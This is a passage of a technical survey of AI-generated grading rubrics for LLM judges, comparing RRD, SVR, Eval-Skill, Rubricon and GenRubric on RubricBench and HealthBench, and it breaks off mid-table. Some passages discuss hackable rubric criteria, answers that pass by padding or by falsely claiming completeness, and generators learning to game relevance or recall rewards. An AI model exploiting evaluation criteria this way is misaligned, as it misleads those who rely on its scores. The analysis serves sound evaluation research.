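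| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

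A rubric written from the question alone lowered both judges' scores by at least 10 points on both benchmarks. RubricBench took some of its pairs from PPE, so the same kind of data gives the opposite result without the filter. The two papers use different models and instructions, but this difference is what one would expect if the filter produced much of the apparent benefit.

It is odd that GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell below 50% with its rubric, since it had no strong bias there to begin with. Ties may partly explain this. Under RRD's scoring rule, an answer wins only if its total is strictly higher, so a rubric of vague criteria that both answers meet produces no winner. If ties count as errors, accuracy can fall below 50% even when no criterion favours the wrong answer.

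RRD beat the judge without a rubric in all four columns, by between 4 and 17.7 points. The largest gain was GPT-4o's on JudgeBench, but RRD's generator had read eight sample answers, half of them from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the judge without a rubric saw only the two answers it was comparing. When Shen and colleagues removed Gemini's answers and kept GPT-4o's, the gain fell by 11 points. The best version of RRD then scored 62.3%, 6.7 points above the judge without a rubric.

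On a hard mathematics question, four answers from a stronger model are close to an answer key. A generator that reads them can write a criterion requiring the right result, so the judge only has to check for it. This may be a good way to improve a judge, but it doesn't show that the rubric was necessary. Testing that would require giving the judge the same eight answers without a rubric.

Without RRD's splitting and filtering, even a rubric written with sample answers did slightly worse than no rubric in three of the four columns.

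Sun and colleagues later tested RRD on RubricBench, using GPT-OSS-120B to write the rubrics and judge the answers. RRD scored 57.6%, above no rubric (55.2%) but below a plain rubric written from the question (59.0%). This is weak evidence against RRD because they were promoting a competing method and had to rebuild RRD from the paper, as its code wasn't available. Their records of how much computation it needed are still useful. For 1,147 questions, it needed 9,176 sample answers and 273,232 checks of a criterion against a sample answer, or about 238 checks per question, before the judge compared any pairs.

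### Learning what to look for from labelled pairs

Other methods learn from many labelled examples and reuse what they learn. Yue and colleagues' own method, Eval-Skill, replaces the rubric for each question with one set of written instructions per domain, such as factual accuracy or mathematics. The instructions contain principles, which are similar to criteria, and a procedure for comparing answers, which can include conditions ("if neither answer is correct, then..."). A model drafts several procedures from 100 labelled cases in the domain, keeps those that give the best verdicts on these cases, and then adds principles.

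On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B scored 70.5% with these instructions, 57.0% with none and 50.6% with its own rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 68.3% to 86.8%. A simpler version without the search among procedures raised Qwen3-8B to 62.9%. Fixed guidance for a whole domain therefore beat criteria tailored to each question, which is some evidence against the view that rubrics are valuable because they are specific. But the comparison is uneven, because the instructions were learned from labelled cases and the self-written rubrics were not. Those cases also came from the same benchmark as the test, so the instructions could have been fitted to the way that benchmark was labelled. When Yue and colleagues turned HealthBench into a pairwise test, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained significantly. They think this is because the task requires medical knowledge and because the answers, which all came from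 Qwen3-8B, were close to one another.

Sun and colleagues' Support Vector Rubrics (SVR) almost eliminates the rubric gap on RubricBench. As the judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% with SVR, 83.1% with the human rubrics and 59.0% with its own rubrics.

SVR doesn't write a rubric for each question. It builds a bank of about 1,000 reusable criteria from some 36,600 labelled pairs in HelpSteer3, by asking a model what the preferred answer in each pair does that the rejected one doesn't. For a new question, a small neural network looks at the words in the question and selects up to six criteria. The judge compares the two answers on each criterion, and the scores combine as follows:

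$$F(x, a, b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, a, b)$$

For question $x$, $\alpha_i(x)$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its general importance, which SVR also learns from the labels. $z_i$ comes from the judge's comparison of the two answers and ranges from +1.25 (only answer $a$ passes, and it is also better on that criterion) to −1.25 (the reverse). Answer $a$ wins if $F$ is positive.

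Suppose a user asks for a short reply to an email. Answer $a$ is brief and answer $b$ adds two paragraphs that nobody requested. With invented weights, the calculation might be:

| Criterion | Combined weight $\alpha_i w_i$ | $z_i$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to what the user asked for | 0.6 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| Gives full background information | 0.1 | −1.25 | −0.125 |
| Uses clearly separated paragraphs | 0.1 | −1.25 | −0.125 |

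The total is +0.5, so the brief answer wins. If all three criteria had a weight of 1, the total would be −1.25, so the padded answer would win.

SVR concentrates training on pairs that the current criteria get wrong or only just get right. It is named after the support vector machine, a classifier whose dividing line depends only on the hardest examples. For each pair, a model writes a new answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one, and SVR derives further criteria from the differences between the two. It repeats this over three rounds and discards criteria that are redundant or rarely matter.

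The weights matter more than any other part of SVR. When Sun and colleagues kept its selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. Asking the model what makes a good answer, instead of what separates two answers, lowered accuracy by only 9.3 points. This suggests that generated rubrics fail more because they don't show which criterion should decide the case than because they lack sensible criteria.

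There are reasons to doubt that SVR has learned to do what the human annotators did. It scored 81.5% using only one criterion per question, chosen from a general stock by a network whose input is little more than word frequencies. Nearly half of the pairs in RubricBench are about code or STEM, and SVR got more than 82% of those right, yet criteria specific to code or STEM account for only 34 of its roughly 45,700 selections on the benchmark. Something more general must be deciding those pairs. It could be a broadly useful criterion such as accuracy, but it could also be a regularity that the filter created, since a criterion against unrequested material will do well on a benchmark that deliberately includes long, polished, wrong answers.

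HelpSteer3 is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the test, which addresses copied text but not shared labelling habits. But labels alone don't guarantee this result, since Skywork, a leading reward model trained on preference data, scored only 61.0% on RubricBench.

SVR and the human rubrics also disagree more than their nearly equal scores suggest. Both were right on 798 pairs and both wrong on 42, while SVR alone was right on 152 and the human rubrics alone on 155. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 789 pairs, so an error by one is little help in predicting an error by the other. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. SVR preferred a tidy list of suggestions to the rewritten text because, unlike the human rubric, it applied no criterion that checked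 whether the answer did what the user asked.

The learned bank worked with four other judge models without retraining, scoring between 77.4% and 82.4%. Outside RubricBench, the gain was much smaller. On the three general benchmarks, SVR averaged 87.2%, against 87.0% for the same judge with no rubric. SVR avoids the losses that self-written rubrics cause on those benchmarks, but its improvement of more than 27 points over no rubric is confined to RubricBench's filtered pairs.

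### A fair set of baselines

Much of the disagreement comes from comparisons in which one side has extra information or does extra work:

| Source of the criteria | Answers seen beforehand | Preference labels used | Work to produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own rubric | None | None | One extra call per question |
| RRD | Eight samples per question | None | About 238 checks per question on RubricBench |
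| Eval-Skill | Answers in the labelled cases | 100 cases per domain | One search per domain |
| SVR | Answers in the labelled pairs | About 36,600 pairs | One training run |
| RubricBench annotators | None | None | Two writers and a reviewer per question |

A fair test would start with a baseline judge that has no rubric but can do as much reasoning as the rubric methods. If a rubric method makes ten calls, the baseline judge should get ten attempts and a majority vote. If the rubric generator reads sample answers, the baseline judge should read them too. If a method learns from labelled pairs, the test should include another version of the judge that sees some of those pairs as worked examples.

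The next baseline is a good generic rubric. It takes almost no effort to produce, and the results from Eval-Skill and SVR suggest that fixed or reusable guidance can do surprisingly well when it sets the right priorities. Without this baseline, an experimenter can't tell whether writing criteria for each question is worth the effort. The next is a rubric the judge writes itself from the question alone, which shows what a more elaborate generator adds. An expert rubric then gives an idea of how much generated rubrics could still improve, provided the same judge applies both kinds in the same way.

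All of these should run on both filtered and unfiltered pairs, since the choice of data can reverse the result. For filtered pairs, it would also help to report how often the preferred answer is the shorter one. If always picking the shorter answer scored 70% on RubricBench, for example, a rubric method's 80% would be much less impressive.

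## Do generated rubrics contain the criteria that experts write?

Preference accuracy can show that a judge did worse with a generated rubric than with a human one, but not what was wrong with the rubric. To find out, researchers compare the two rubrics criterion by criterion. On RubricBench, five generators missed between 46% and 74% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. However, these figures depend heavily on what counts as a match.

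### Counting the matches

Suppose that the expert rubric has $M$ criteria and the generated one has $K$. Let $H$ be the number of expert criteria that at least one generated criterion matches, and $U$ the number of generated criteria that match no expert criterion. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{H}{M} \qquad \text{unmatched-item rate} = \frac{U}{K} \qquad \text{precision} = 1 - \frac{U}{K}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{recall} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall} + \text{precision}}$$

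F1 combines the two into one number, which stays low if either is low.

For example, an expert rubric might have 5 criteria and a generated one 13. If three of the 13 match an expert criterion, but two of them match the same expert criterion, the generator has recovered only 2 of the 5. Recall is 2/5 = 0.40, the unmatched-item rate is 10/13 = 0.77, and precision is 3/13 = 0.23. F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.23 / (0.40 + 0.23), or about 0.29.

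This is close to an average result on RubricBench. Zhang and colleagues tested five existing methods that prompt a model to write a checklist:

| Method | Recall | Unmatched-item rate | F1 | Criteria per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 53.8% | 68.7% | 38.2 | 14.6 |
| OpenRubrics | 47.5% | 72.6% | 31.5 | 15.4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 40.4% | 76.2% | 28.3 | 13.2 |
| RocketEval | 35.4% | 54.1% | 38.3 | 4.4 |
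| TICK | 26.3% | 74.1% | 24.8 | 6.3 |

(F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100 here. It is slightly lower than the formula gives for the averages in each row, probably because they calculated it for each question first.)

CheckEval has the highest recall, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because it starts from broad criteria that people chose. RocketEval has the same F1 as CheckEval but writes roughly two unmatched criteria per question, while CheckEval writes roughly ten. Which is better depends on whether the extra criteria do any harm, and F1 doesn't measure that.

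F1 also doesn't reliably predict which rubrics give better verdicts. CheckEval beat OpenRubrics on all three measures, but when DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote and applied the rubrics, its preference accuracy was 53.8% with CheckEval and 57.8% with OpenRubrics. OpenRubrics also had a lower F1 than RocketEval, but its accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash was slightly higher (58.1% against 56.6%). These are only a few comparisons, and different models may have written the rubrics in the matching test, but the results are a reason not to choose a generator by F1 alone.

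### Strict about the wrong things

Zhang and colleagues also had Claude 4.5 Haiku score 574 human-written criteria and 732 generated ones for strictness and necessity, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A strictness score of 5 means that the criterion requires exact wording, formatting or counts, and a 1 means that it is too vague to enforce. A necessity score of 5 means that the criterion covers something the user asked for or couldn't do without, and a 1 means that it covers something irrelevant or invented.

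| | Human criteria | Generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strictness | 3.26 | 3.39 |
| Mean necessity | 3.83 | 3.68 |
| Strictness of 5 | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| Necessity of 1 | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| High strictness, low necessity | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| Correlation between the two | 0.31 | 0.13 |

People tended to be strict where the request called for it, and models were less consistent about this. The averages are close, though, and the scorer may be unreliable, since it rated a tenth of the human criteria as irrelevant or invented even though two annotators and a reviewer had agreed on them.

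One of their examples shows how damaging an unnecessary strict criterion can be. A user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database with its own query language, and wants it to handle every case. The human rubric requires the answer to say that this is unrealistic, state which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The generated rubric requires the code to handle every case, and to use a particular library and design pattern that the user never mentioned.

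One answer offers a partial converter but claims that it handles everything. The other admits that full coverage isn't feasible and implements a limited version. The second answer wins under the human rubric, but the first wins under the generated rubric because its false claim of completeness passes and the second answer's admitted limit counts as a failure.

A second example is more debatable. A user writes only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without an interest rate. The human rubric requires asking for the rate before calculating anything. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3%. Plenty of users would be happy with an estimate based on a stated assumption, so a rubric could reasonably allow one.

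In the SQL case, the feasibility criterion determines the verdict, but it has the same weight in recall as any other criterion. A rubric that recovered only the other two human criteria would have 67% recall, and a judge using it could still pick the wrong answer.

### Is an unmatched criterion a bad one?

Some unmatched criteria are bad, such as the requirement to use a particular code library. But RubricBench's annotators tried to list only the essentials, so a generated criterion can be valid without matching any of theirs.

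A long rubric will therefore have a high unmatched-item rate even if it is good. If the human rubric has 5 criteria, and a generator recovers each of them once and adds 10 other sensible ones, its recall is 100% but its unmatched-item rate is 67%, just below CheckEval's 68.7%. CheckEval's low recall is a problem, but its unmatched-item rate is weak evidence of whether its extra criteria are good.

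The necessity scores suggest that most of the unmatched criteria aren't irrelevant. Between 54% and 76% of generated criteria were unmatched, but Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the lowest score to only 17.9%. Even if all of those were unmatched, they would make up at most about a third of the unmatched criteria. The rest would include some that are tangential and others that a different expert might have written.

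Some unmatched items may not be separate criteria. The OpenRubrics instructions that Zhang and colleagues print ask for a list of "pitfalls" that restate the essential criteria in reverse. In their example, a rubric requires exactly five points and later lists fewer or more than five as a pitfall. The instructions also ask for up to four section headings. Zhang and colleagues split each rubric into criteria at the line breaks and removed the empty lines. If they left the headings in, each one counted as an unmatched criterion, and removing four would lower OpenRubrics' rate of unmatched criteria from about 73% to about 63%.

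Zhang and colleagues have no human baseline, but they could get one by calculating the recall of one annotator's draft rubric against the other's. A model's 50% recall would be a serious failure if people recovered 90% of each other's criteria, but close to the best anyone could expect if they recovered 55%.

### What counts as a match?

Generated and expert criteria are rarely identical, so comparing them requires a rule for what counts as a match. RubricBench uses a strict rule, under which a generated criterion matches an expert's only if it tests the same requirement and isn't much broader or vaguer, so that nearly the same answers would pass both. This penalizes generators that split criteria, as Recursive Rubric Decomposition does. Three narrow criteria might together fully cover an expert's broad one, yet none of them would match it.

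The model Qwen3-30B-A3B applied the rule. When experts labelled 200 of the generated criteria themselves, they agreed with the model 79% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most criteria match nothing. If the experts and the model had each labelled 70% of the criteria as unmatched, at random, they would have agreed 58% of the time.

Skalnes and colleagues tested how much the definition of a match matters, using rubrics that three models wrote for 105 HealthBench questions. They first had a model rate the similarity of each pair of criteria from 0 to 9, and calculated F1 from each criterion's best rating, which gave about 0.5. They then tried three yes/no definitions. Under the first, two criteria match if knowing whether an answer passes one is a strong clue to whether it passes the other. Under the second, they match if editing a failing answer to pass the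 generated criterion would also make it pass the expert one. Under the third, they match if the generated criterion logically implies the expert one, so that any answer that passes the generated criterion must also pass the expert one. F1 fell to as low as 0.1 under the third definition.

The swollen calf question shows how this can happen. Suppose that the expert criterion is "Advises medical assessment the same day", and that a model has written three criteria of its own:

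| Generated criterion | Strong clue | Edit carries over | Logically implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to go to an emergency department today | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treats the symptoms as urgent | Yes | Probably | No |
| Says that the symptoms could mean a blood clot | Probably | No | No |

An answer that mentions a clot will usually recommend seeing a doctor quickly, but someone could add a sentence about clots to an answer without adding that advice. The same three criteria could have a precision anywhere from 1/3 to 3/3.

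The similarity ratings have the same problem, because turning them into matches requires a cutoff. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), for instance, reports missed and "hallucinated" criteria at a chosen threshold. Skalnes and colleagues give the share of generated criteria that would count as matched at each cutoff. These are the figures for criteria that an answer from GPT-5.6 Terra already passed:

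| Minimum similarity | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 81% | 69% |
| 5 | 46% | 53% | 41% |
| 7 | 26% | 29% | 22% |
| 9 | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The unmatched-item rate for Claude Opus 5 could be 31% or 97%, depending on how a match is defined. The three generators rank in the same order at every cutoff in the table, which suggests that matching is more useful for comparing generators under one fixed rule than for measuring how good any of them is. But the differences between generators can be too small to matter. Their F1 scores from similarity ratings were within 0.04 of one another, while changing the definition of a match moved F1 by about 0.4.

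Criteria can be compared without using a model as the matcher. Hong, Li and colleagues studied rubrics for checking whether an AI agent has reproduced a research paper's experiments in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (2026). They measured lexical similarity with ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences, and semantic similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. According to Skalnes and colleagues, two criteria match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is above 0.7.

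This makes the matching repeatable, but the 0.7 cutoff is still a choice, and the scores don't always reflect whether two criteria mean the same thing. ROUGE gives a good paraphrase a low score, but gives "recommends massaging the calf" a high score when the expert wrote "does not recommend massaging the calf". Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but they can also place a statement close to its negation.

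Hong and colleagues compared four ways of generating rubrics, using two models. The more elaborate methods produced rubrics whose scores agreed much better with those from the reference rubrics, and the best came close to the human baseline. The generated criteria became only modestly more similar to the reference criteria, so a generated rubric can apparently become a much better substitute for an expert's without coming to resemble it much. The generated rubrics were still often too fine-grained, tended to produce high scores, and were less tailored to the paper's field.

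### Looking for the faults directly

Another approach is to ask what is wrong with a rubric, without comparing it to an expert's list. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose a classification of nine faults called RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy), based on research into educational testing. With invented examples for the calf question, the nine are:

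| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective wording | "Is suitably reassuring" |
| Ungrounded check | "Gives the correct risk of a clot after a long flight", with no figure for the judge to check against |
| Several requirements in one | "Advises same-day assessment and asks about recent surgery" |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about when to call an ambulance |
| Misalignment | "Recommends a good airline seat for next time" |
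| Rigidity | "Uses the words 'deep vein thrombosis'" |
| Redundancy | "Advises seeing a doctor today" and "Tells the user to get medical help today" |
| Hackability | "Lists at least ten symptoms", which an answer can satisfy by padding |
| Miscalibrated weights | 7 points for asking about surgery and 3 for same-day assessment |

Identifying the type of each flaw is more informative than an unmatched-item rate because different flaws need different repairs. In the SQL case, the generated rubric has a missing criterion (feasibility) and a rigid one (the code library). *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies RIFT to medical benchmarks, defines a missing criterion as a checkable requirement that the prompt implies and the rubric omits, so an expert rubric can have missing criteria too. Finding them still requires noticing what the prompt implies, which models are not very good at.

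Aich and colleagues tried to detect the faults automatically. They took 60 rubrics that experts had written for office tasks and command-line tasks, and had a model damage them in known ways, for example by deleting, merging or rewriting half of the criteria. This produced 720 damaged rubrics, covering every fault except miscalibrated weights, which they tested separately. They then measured 17 properties of each rubric. One is the content validity ratio, which is based on how many members of a panel call a criterion essential:

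$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the panel and $n_e$ is the number of votes for "essential". With a panel of five, four votes give (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6, and one vote gives −0.6.

On the 480 rubrics with half their criteria damaged, a simple classifier identified the fault from changes in these properties 75.0% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.7%. The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled examples and was given the differences between each rubric's measurements and those of the undamaged original. Claude was given only the rubric and the task, and its test also included the 60 originals. A newly generated rubric has no undamaged original to compare it with, so the 75% doesn't apply to checking one. Claude's result is still discouraging, since it labelled only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

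Another problem is that the panel's five "experts" are GPT-5.5 playing roles such as a cardiologist or a paramedic. This makes it hard to interpret the paper's most striking result, that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria. The experts who wrote those rubrics may have weighted them badly, but it is equally possible that GPT-5.5's ratings of which criteria were essential were wrong, which would be unsurprising given the RubricBench results. A panel of real experts could show which explanation is right.

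Training a generator on such measures can teach it to write worse rubrics. Merging several criteria into one made the rubrics worse, because a judge could no longer give credit for each part, but it raised their average relevance score, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task. A generator rewarded for relevance would therefore learn to write long compound criteria. Matching generated criteria to expert ones can create similar incentives. Rewarding recall alone encourages a generator to list as many criteria as possible, while rewarding precision alone encourages it to write only the two or three that any expert would include.

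## Do generated rubrics score answers as expert rubrics do?

Two rubrics can have few criteria in common and still put answers in the same order. The order matters more than the wording when the goal is only to find which of several models answers best, so many researchers compare scores instead of criteria. In tests so far, the best generated rubrics agree only moderately with expert rubrics about which answers are better. They also seem much more useful for detecting that an answer has got worse than for finding ways to improve a good one.

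### Comparing two rankings

Score correlation starts with several answers to the same question. A judge grades each answer with the expert rubric and again with the generated one, and the experimenter ranks the answers by each set of scores. Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$ (rho), then measures how similar the two rankings are. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

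where $n$ is the number of answers and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and a value near 0 means little relation between the two. Here are invented scores for four answers to the swollen calf question:

| Answer | Expert score | Expert rank | Generated score | Generated rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
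| A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.85 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 2 | 0.80 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0.27 | 4 | 0.70 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho$ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The rubrics agree on the order of four of the six pairs of answers, but the generated rubric puts the third-best answer first. Its scores are also much higher than the expert rubric's, which doesn't affect $\rho$. The higher scores are harmless when comparing models, but they matter when a developer has set a pass mark of, say, 0.7.

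### Rubricon and its rivals

The best average correlation that Tkachenko and colleagues report is close to 0.4. They tested Rubricon, their system for drafting, expanding and pruning rubrics, on four benchmarks that have expert rubrics. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote one answer per task. None of these answers was used to build the rubrics, and several came from models newer than GPT-5.1, which wrote Rubricon's rubrics. This is a sensible precaution, since developers will want to use a rubric on models released after it was written.

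GPT-5 mini graded every answer three times with each rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues calculated $\rho$ separately for each round of grading, then averaged over rounds, tasks and benchmarks. The averages for the rival methods below come from their results on the four benchmarks:

| Method | Model writing the rubric | Material besides the question | Average $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | GPT-5.1 | Sample answers, any expert material | 0.428 |
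| RRD | GPT-5.1 | Sample answers, any expert material | 0.393 |
| Coding agent, free to choose its own procedure | GPT-5.1 | Sample answers, any expert material | 0.318 |
| QSRG with context | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sample answers, any expert material | 0.300 |
| QSRG | Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 0.246 |
| OpenRubrics | Qwen3-8B | None | 0.167 |

Rubricon's average is only 0.035 higher than RRD's, and each average has a standard error of about 0.02, combined from the four benchmarks. The comparison is more precise than those errors suggest because both methods were tested on the same tasks. However, the averages weight each benchmark equally, although one has 28 tasks and another has 1,704.

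Rubricon's larger lead, over the trained generators (QSRG and OpenRubrics), comes mostly from a stronger model and more information, and less from its procedure. The trained generators are much smaller models, and in their standard form they received only the question. Rubricon also received sample answers and, on two benchmarks, a physician's example answer or an expert's step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.1's drafts with this material already averaged 0.359 before any selection or refinement, higher than every competing method except RRD.

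The grading method may also have favoured Rubricon. The judge didn't see the question, and Rubricon's criteria are designed for that. OpenRubrics' general principles leave out concrete facts, so they would probably work better with a judge that saw the question.

As a simple baseline, Tkachenko and colleagues pooled all the criteria from Rubricon's five drafts, duplicates included. The merged rubrics scored 0.402, slightly above RRD and more than halfway from Rubricon's selected draft (0.364) to its final result. But they averaged 103 criteria, against 32 for the finished rubrics, so the judge had about three times as much to check. The main benefit of Rubricon's adding and pruning over this baseline was a shorter rubric, with a modest improvement in agreement.

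### Training a generator without labels

The trained generators in that comparison learned from preference labels. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a generator on whether its rubrics agree with one another. They first train Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate about 207,000 existing rubrics, then use reinforcement learning on questions alone.

For each question, the generator writes eight rubrics, and a second model writes an answer to suit each one. That model then grades every answer with every rubric. The main reward for rubric $i$ is the average mark that its answer receives:

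$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the number of points that the answer written for rubric $i$ earns under rubric $j$, $P_j$ is the maximum score under rubric $j$, and $m$ is the number of rubrics in a valid format. With three rubrics, an answer that earned full marks under its own rubric, 60% under the second and 80% under the third would give its rubric a reward of 0.8. An answer written for a narrow rubric tends to do well only under that rubric. Rubrics also earn smaller rewards for separating the answers and for not repeating themselves.

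The generator can't learn from the reward about something that all eight rubrics omit. If none of them has a criterion for the ambulance warning in the calf case, an answer without it loses no points.

Chen and colleagues tested the result on 700 questions with expert rubrics, including 300 from HealthBench. Eight models answered each question. The table gives the average $\rho$ for the strongest rubric writers and one weaker model, with rubric length in tokens, the word fragments that models process:

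| Rubric writer | Rubric length | All eight answers | All eight, medical questions only | Three best answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRubric-14B | 1,266 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.179 |
| GenRubric-8B | 1,253 | 0.453 | 0.321 | 0.209 |
| GPT-5.2 | 646 | 0.434 | 0.312 | 0.171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 511 | 0.406 | 0.241 | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 300 | 0.275 | 0.202 | 0.070 |

The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 0.324 after imitation to 0.452 after reinforcement learning, so agreement among generated rubrics seems to be a useful training signal. It slightly outperforms the much larger GPT-5.2, although its rubrics are about twice as long. Some of GenRubric's lead may come from length, given how much Tkachenko and colleagues gained by pooling drafts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better systems tended to write longer rubrics, but say length alone isn't enough.

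GenRubric scored 0.457 and Rubricon 0.428, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different questions, answers and judges. Medicine was the hardest of GenRubric's four domains, and medical questions make up a larger share of its test than of Rubricon's average.

Even the better figures leave a lot of room for error. Chen and colleagues also checked how often the answer ranked first by the generated rubric was one that the expert rubric ranked first. The best rate was 38%, for GenRubric-8B, and GPT-5.2 managed 22%. (A tie for first place counts as a failure if any of the tied answers wasn't among the expert's best, so vague rubrics do badly on this measure.)

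### Why the choice of answers changes the result

The last column of the table shows that the result depends heavily on which answers the judge grades. When Chen and colleagues removed the obviously weaker answers and kept only the three that the expert rubric scored highest, every correlation fell by more than half, even though the rubrics were the same.

Both rubrics rank D last among the four invented answers. If D is removed, the squared differences still add up to 6, but there are only three answers, so $\rho$ drops from 0.4 to −0.5. Keeping the original four and adding a fifth answer that both rubrics rank last raises $\rho$ to 0.7. An experimenter can therefore make the same generated rubric look good or bad by including or leaving out easy cases.

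The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. When three good answers have almost the same expert score, one wrong verdict by the judge can reorder them, and the experts themselves might disagree about which is best. But developers often want to compare strong models, or successive versions of one model, and the figure for the three best answers is more relevant to that than the figure for all eight.

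In their own HealthBench tests, Skalnes and colleagues also found that the correlation changed with which models answered the questions, although the order of the rubric generators stayed fairly stable. Like matching criteria, the correlation is safer for ranking generators under identical conditions than for judging how good a single generator is.

Results for a single question can vary widely. In the peanut allergy example, Tkachenko and colleagues report a correlation of 0.61 for the first draft. Adding four criteria lowered it to 0.42, and deleting seven raised it to 0.93. With only eight answers, a few changes of rank are enough to shift the correlation this much, so the averages over hundreds of questions are more reliable than any one example.

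Averages can also hide failures. If a rubric gives all eight answers the same score, $\rho$ is undefined, and both Chen and colleagues and Skalnes and colleagues leave that question out of the average. The average would therefore exclude some of the worst results from a generator whose rubrics often fail to separate the answers.

*RubricRAG* uses "correlation" for a different comparison. It takes one physician-written answer to each question and checks whether the answers that score high on the expert rubrics also score high on the generated ones. This shows whether the two sets of rubrics are strict on the same questions, but not whether they would give the highest score to the same answer if a question had several.

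*RubricRAG* also tests whether a rubric scores the physician's answer above a deliberately poor one. A model writes the poor answer by responding to the question while trying to satisfy rubrics from unrelated questions. When Skalnes and colleagues repeated this test, the expert rubrics scored the physician's answer higher only about 60% of the time. One reason is that the method doesn't reliably make answers poor. When they had eight models answer with an unrelated rubric in the prompt, seven lost only 9% to 27% of the expert criteria that their ordinary answers had met. Tkachenko and colleagues had separately found that the physicians' answers don't score very highly on HealthBench's own rubrics. A generated rubric that fails this test may therefore have correctly scored the better answer higher.

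### Editing the answer

A generated rubric can mislead someone who wants to improve answers, even if its scores correlate highly with an expert rubric's. Suppose the expert rubric rewards the right dose and the generated one rewards a clear layout. Stronger models tend to do better at both, so the two rubrics will rank models in much the same order, but improving an answer's layout won't correct its dose.

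Interventional transfer checks for this by changing the answer itself. First, a model answers the question, and a judge checks the answer against both rubrics. The same model then edits its answer so that it passes every criterion in one rubric, changing as little else as possible. It doesn't see the other rubric while doing this. Finally, the judge checks the edited answer against that other rubric. If $P$ and $F$ are the numbers of criteria in the other rubric that the answer passes and fails, the transfer is

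$$Q^{+} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{F_{\text{before}}}$$

The editing can also run in the opposite direction, so that the answer fails every criterion in the first rubric. The measure is then

$$Q^{-} = \frac{F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose the original answer passes six of an expert rubric's ten criteria and fails four. The model then edits the answer to pass the whole generated rubric, and the answer now passes one of the four expert criteria it had failed. If nothing else changes, $Q^{+}$ = (7 − 6)/4 = 0.25. If the edit also removes a warning that the experts wanted, the answer is back to six passes and $Q^{+}$ = 0. If it removes two such warnings, $Q^{+}$ = −0.25. For $Q^{-}$, the model instead edits the original answer to fail the generated rubric. If that edit also makes the answer fail four of the six expert criteria it had passed,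 $Q^{-}$ = (8 − 4)/6, or about 0.67.

Unlike a correlation, these figures can be read directly as the net share of criteria that moved, out of those that could have. Skalnes and colleagues pool the criteria from all questions before dividing, so questions with longer rubrics count for more.

### The HealthBench case study

Skalnes and colleagues tried this on 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of the benchmark's seven themes, leaving out those in HealthBench Hard. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote and edited the answers. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a rubric from the question alone, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the verdicts, by majority vote over three attempts. There are four possible tests, because the model can edit for either rubric and in either direction:

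| The edited answer must | Rubric measured | Practical use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the generated rubric | Expert | Improving answers by working towards the generated rubric | Significant gain only for Opus 5's rubrics, 11% |
| Pass the expert rubric | Generated | Registering a better answer | Significant gain only for Qwen's rubrics, not clearly larger than the others' |
| Fail the generated rubric | Expert | Trusting a fall in the generated score | Loss of 55–70% |
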